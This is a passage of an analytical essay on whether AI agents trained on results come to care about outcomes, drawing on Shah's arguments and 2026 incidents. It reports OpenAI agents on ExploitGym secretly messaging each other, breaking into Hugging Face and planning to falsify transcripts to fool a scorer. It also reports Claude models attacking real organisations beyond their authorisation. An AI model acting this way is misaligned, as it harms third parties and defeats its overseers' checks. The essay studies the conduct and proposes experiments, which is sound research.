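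Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theory of health points could be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide which patients to treat first, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help with that, but he thought it would harm a doctor designing an artificial liver, because health points don't describe cells or metabolism. Similarly, someone designing an AI needs to know how its concepts and motives work, which a utility function doesn't describe.

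Ngo's objection is strongest against the idea that a system will notice its own conflicts and correct them, because we would have to know what a conflict is in a neural network. Researchers have since decoded information about preferred outcomes from language models, but have not shown that this information causes the models' choices.

The other two kinds of pressure do not depend on such an account. The gym assistant's owner can see the waste on a bank statement and has a reason to retrain the assistant, however it works internally. But whether the assistant comes to care about outcomes depends on how the owner retrains it. The owner could stop the waste by rewarding it for saving money over the year, which might make it care about the bank balance, or by training it never to accept an upgrade without asking.

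### What people will pay for

In an essay that came just before *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), Shah considered whether people will build goal-directed agents. One reason to think they will is economic, since people have goals and want powerful AI to help achieve them. Shah distinguished this argument from the claim that any superintelligent AI must have goals. If the reason is economic, researchers could look for designs that do the same work without goals of their own and persuade others to use them.

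Shah's example of such a design is Google Maps, which finds good plans but doesn't try to get anyone to follow them. One critic replied that Google Maps works within a road model that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system would build its own model of the world. The critic argued that any such model good enough to plan with would show that resources and influence are useful. The critic also doubted that having a person carry out the plan helps. In the critic's view, people who follow a plan they can't understand are just an extension of the AI, and people who can understand it could check it and let the AI carry it out.

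This shows why people might hand over the work, but knowing that resources are useful for a plan is different from wanting the plan to succeed. A chess book can explain why a queen is valuable without trying to capture one. The economic argument therefore depends on whether people will want an AI that acts on its plans and keeps going despite obstacles. For some tasks people clearly do want this, since by late 2026 companies were selling agents that work on software for a day or more.

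Even then, the AI may be pursuing a goal only because its user has it. Shah imagined an assistant that helps him pursue one goal and switches to another as soon as he changes his mind. It seems to be aimed at "whatever Shah wants" more than at either goal, and it has no reason to stop him from changing his mind. We can test for this by changing the instructions halfway through a task. This kind of assistant will drop the old task, but one that cares about the old result will try to finish it.

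Competition could favour agents with longer plans. Another commenter under Shah's post imagined an agent that offers people whatever they want until the year 2200 in return for everything afterwards. People who act as if they care little about the distant future might accept, and the patient agent would end up with nearly everything. But developers would have to produce such an agent before it could gain power this way.

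About a year after the original post, Shah said he had become more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed. He had doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks could lead to general intelligence, but now found this more plausible. He added that it was still unclear whether systems trained this way would have goals.

### What training on results removes

The argument in the comments on Shah's post resumed in 2026, after agents run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One commenter questioned whether Shah's objection had ever made sense, arguing that almost any training that grades results will penalise an agent for going in circles, as evolution does to animals. Training would eliminate a preference for trading fruit in circles for ever, even though someone can always imagine an agent that has it. The commenter thought the break-in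 illustrated this, because agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too disorganised to manage it.

Another commenter replied that this was an argument about training, whereas Shah had denied only that coherence by itself makes an agent care about outcomes. This commenter agreed that training on results could make an agent care about them, and strongly expected powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes. But because there is no proof of this, it may still be possible to build an AI that does not, which the commenter thought important for making AI safe.

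A third defended the title of Shah's post. We could derive goal-directedness from coherence by defining "coherent" as "effective at bringing about future outcomes", but that would put the conclusion into the definition.

So the two sides mostly agree about the logic, but not about how many of an agent's preferences about how to do a task are removed by training on results. Such training discourages only preferences that lower the score. Suppose developers give a coding agent 50 steps for each task and reward it if the finished program passes its tests. An agent that likes to rename every file and then change the names back will run out of steps more often, so training will weaken the habit. But a preference for reading files in alphabetical order may not affect how many tasks the agent finishes, in which case training will leave it alone.

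People want an AI to have some of those preferences. If the agent refuses to delete a test that its program fails, it will score lower on tasks where deleting the test is the easiest way to pass. Training could weaken that refusal just as it weakens the habit of renaming files. Developers can prevent this by grading how the agent did the work as well as the result, but then they are training it to care about more than the final state.

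Training can also produce the right results without producing a desire for them. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* endorses Alexander Turner's argument that reward shapes how a network thinks but need not become what the trained agent wants. Three coding agents might write equally good programs, one because it wants rewards, another because it wants programs that work, and the third because it has learned which step usually follows which. If they always get the same score, their scores give no basis for selecting one over the others.

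The third possibility matters because even a system with no preference about resources could learn to take them. One commenter under Shah's post had noted that superhuman chess programs do not shut down other software to free memory for themselves. Another explained how a program could learn to do this. A program that considers many moves at once can use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may then close other programs. With more memory available, the chess program can look further ahead and win more games. Training would reinforce the moves that led to this, although the program would contain no representation of other software. The case is hypothetical, but it means that taking resources does not by itself show that a system has a goal that calls for them.

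### What the agents at Hugging Face were trying to do

The break-in is the most detailed evidence so far about what agents trained on results pursue when nobody stops them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

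In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This was impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

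Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder described the attack in July, after OpenAI first reported it, as an attempt to steal the answers. But within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they had no need to steal it. They had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they looked for ways to make it appear that they had used it.

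The scorer OpenAI used made no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they had calculated. An observer who knew only the rules and the agents' actions might have concluded that the agents did not care about their scores, since for days they ignored an easy way to get a perfect score. But the same actions fit an effort to score well once the observer takes into account what the agents believed about the scorer. So a test of what an agent wants can give the wrong answer if the experimenter is mistaken about what the agent believes.

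One agent's apparent loss of interest in Hugging Face is also evidence. This agent, one of the main organisers, hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the programs it had to attack, and it assigned other agents to look. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, which suggests that it valued access to Hugging Face only as a means. As instrumental convergence predicts, a goal as ordinary as passing a test led agents to collect passwords and take control of other people's computers.

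Wanting a high score for oneself does not explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt but give the others information. Many of these agents had little to lose, because their budget was nearly gone or they believed the scorer would fail them anyway, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had nothing to gain either. One recruiter told an agent that it would lose no score and that the result could save hundreds of others.

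Some agents also set up automatic signals that would tell the others about the scorer after their own run had ended. A utility function that covers only the agent's own score would give it no reason to do this. A utility function that covers every agent's score would explain the signals, but so would a learned habit of helping whoever asks. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes involved cooperating with other agents.

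The agents' written reasoning supports the idea that they were trying to satisfy a scorer. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw where agents considered falsifying their transcripts, the agents always gave the automated scorer as the reason, never human readers. Yet they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which a scorer that could read the full transcript would also see. Perhaps they did not realise this, or perhaps they were less focused on the score than this description implies. They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so a misunderstanding of the rules does not explain why they joined in.

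Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to analyse so many transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not run the other model, an internal OpenAI system that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so they could not repeat the episode with one fact changed. OpenAI also excluded from their investigation the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

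### What Claude did when the evidence changed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined cases in which Claude models had attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a mistake in the setup. Anthropic changed the facts of these cases and ran its models again.

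In July Anthropic said that Claude seemed to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. In September Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its own statements.

In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic restarted the run from various points and edited what the model saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt, it should have attacked less often as the evidence of a real target grew stronger. It did become more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the transcript.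 These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the model's involvement in the task had biased its reading of the evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A utility function that depends only on whether the model gets the flag cannot explain this, because the flag was the same with and without the hints. The function would also have to depend on whether the attack was authorised, which is a fact about how the model got the flag.

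An internal research model was carrying out an attack, having concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack most of the time. Stopping was therefore apparently unusual for the model, and the original run alone is weak evidence of a firm limit.

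Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. The experiments support the claim about recklessness better than the claim that there were no other goals, because a model with another goal would have revealed it only if the exercise had given it something to gain by departing from the task. Anthropic makes Claude and so has an interest in the answer, though it has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

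### Three descriptions and how to separate them

Someone could describe the agents in these incidents as seeking a high score, completing the task they were given, or playing a determined hacker in a story about a hacking contest. The last is a serious possibility because language models first learn by imitating human-written text, which includes many such stories. In an ordinary exercise, all three descriptions fit, because a determined hacker completes the task and gets a high score.

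The second fits the Hugging Face agents poorly, because their instructions said to use only the specified weakness and they put enormous effort into making it look as if they had complied. It fits the Claude models better, because their instructions did not say which computers were off limits.

Two changes to the exercise would help separate all three. The experimenters could show the agents convincing evidence that the scorer accepts any correct flag, however the agents obtained it. Separately, the experimenters could keep the task and scoring the same but tell the agents that they are cautious security auditors at a bank.

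| Description | The scorer accepts any correct flag | The agent is a cautious auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks a high score | Submits a calculated flag and stops | Acts much as before |
| Completes the task as instructed | Keeps trying the specified weakness, or reports that it cannot work | Acts much as before |
| Plays a determined hacker | Keeps attacking | Becomes much more careful |

If agents that had attacked other companies' computers stopped as soon as they could get full marks without doing so, that would be good evidence that they were seeking a score. If they kept working until they found a legitimate solution, they would seem to care about the task itself. These predictions don't perfectly separate the two explanations. A score-seeker might infer from the second change that the scorer rewards caution, so the experimenters would also have to tell it exactly how scoring works. An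 agent might also combine the aims, pursuing a score in the way the character it has been asked to play would.

The descriptions also lead to different predictions about shutdown. An agent that wants a high score on one task has a reason to keep running until it gets one, and perhaps to protect the score afterwards. An agent playing an auditor might welcome being switched off if an auditor would. The incidents offer only weak evidence about this. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some waited for access to return and one told the others that a password no longer worked. But the main organisers had already stopped running by then.

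There is even less evidence about how these tendencies arose. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training but could not find a single cause. The bias appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the rewards directly encouraged it. More training on good conduct reduced the bias. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that the exercise was simulated.

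These comparisons suggest that developers can change how far a model will go to get a result, but the models differed in many ways besides their training on results. A better test would start with several copies of one model and reward some only for results, some for results obtained within stated limits, and some for imitating careful people. Experimenters could then give every copy an impossible task and an unauthorised way to appear to complete it. If training on results makes systems care about outcomes, the copies rewarded only for results should use the unauthorised method more often, and keep doing so when the setting and wording of the task change.
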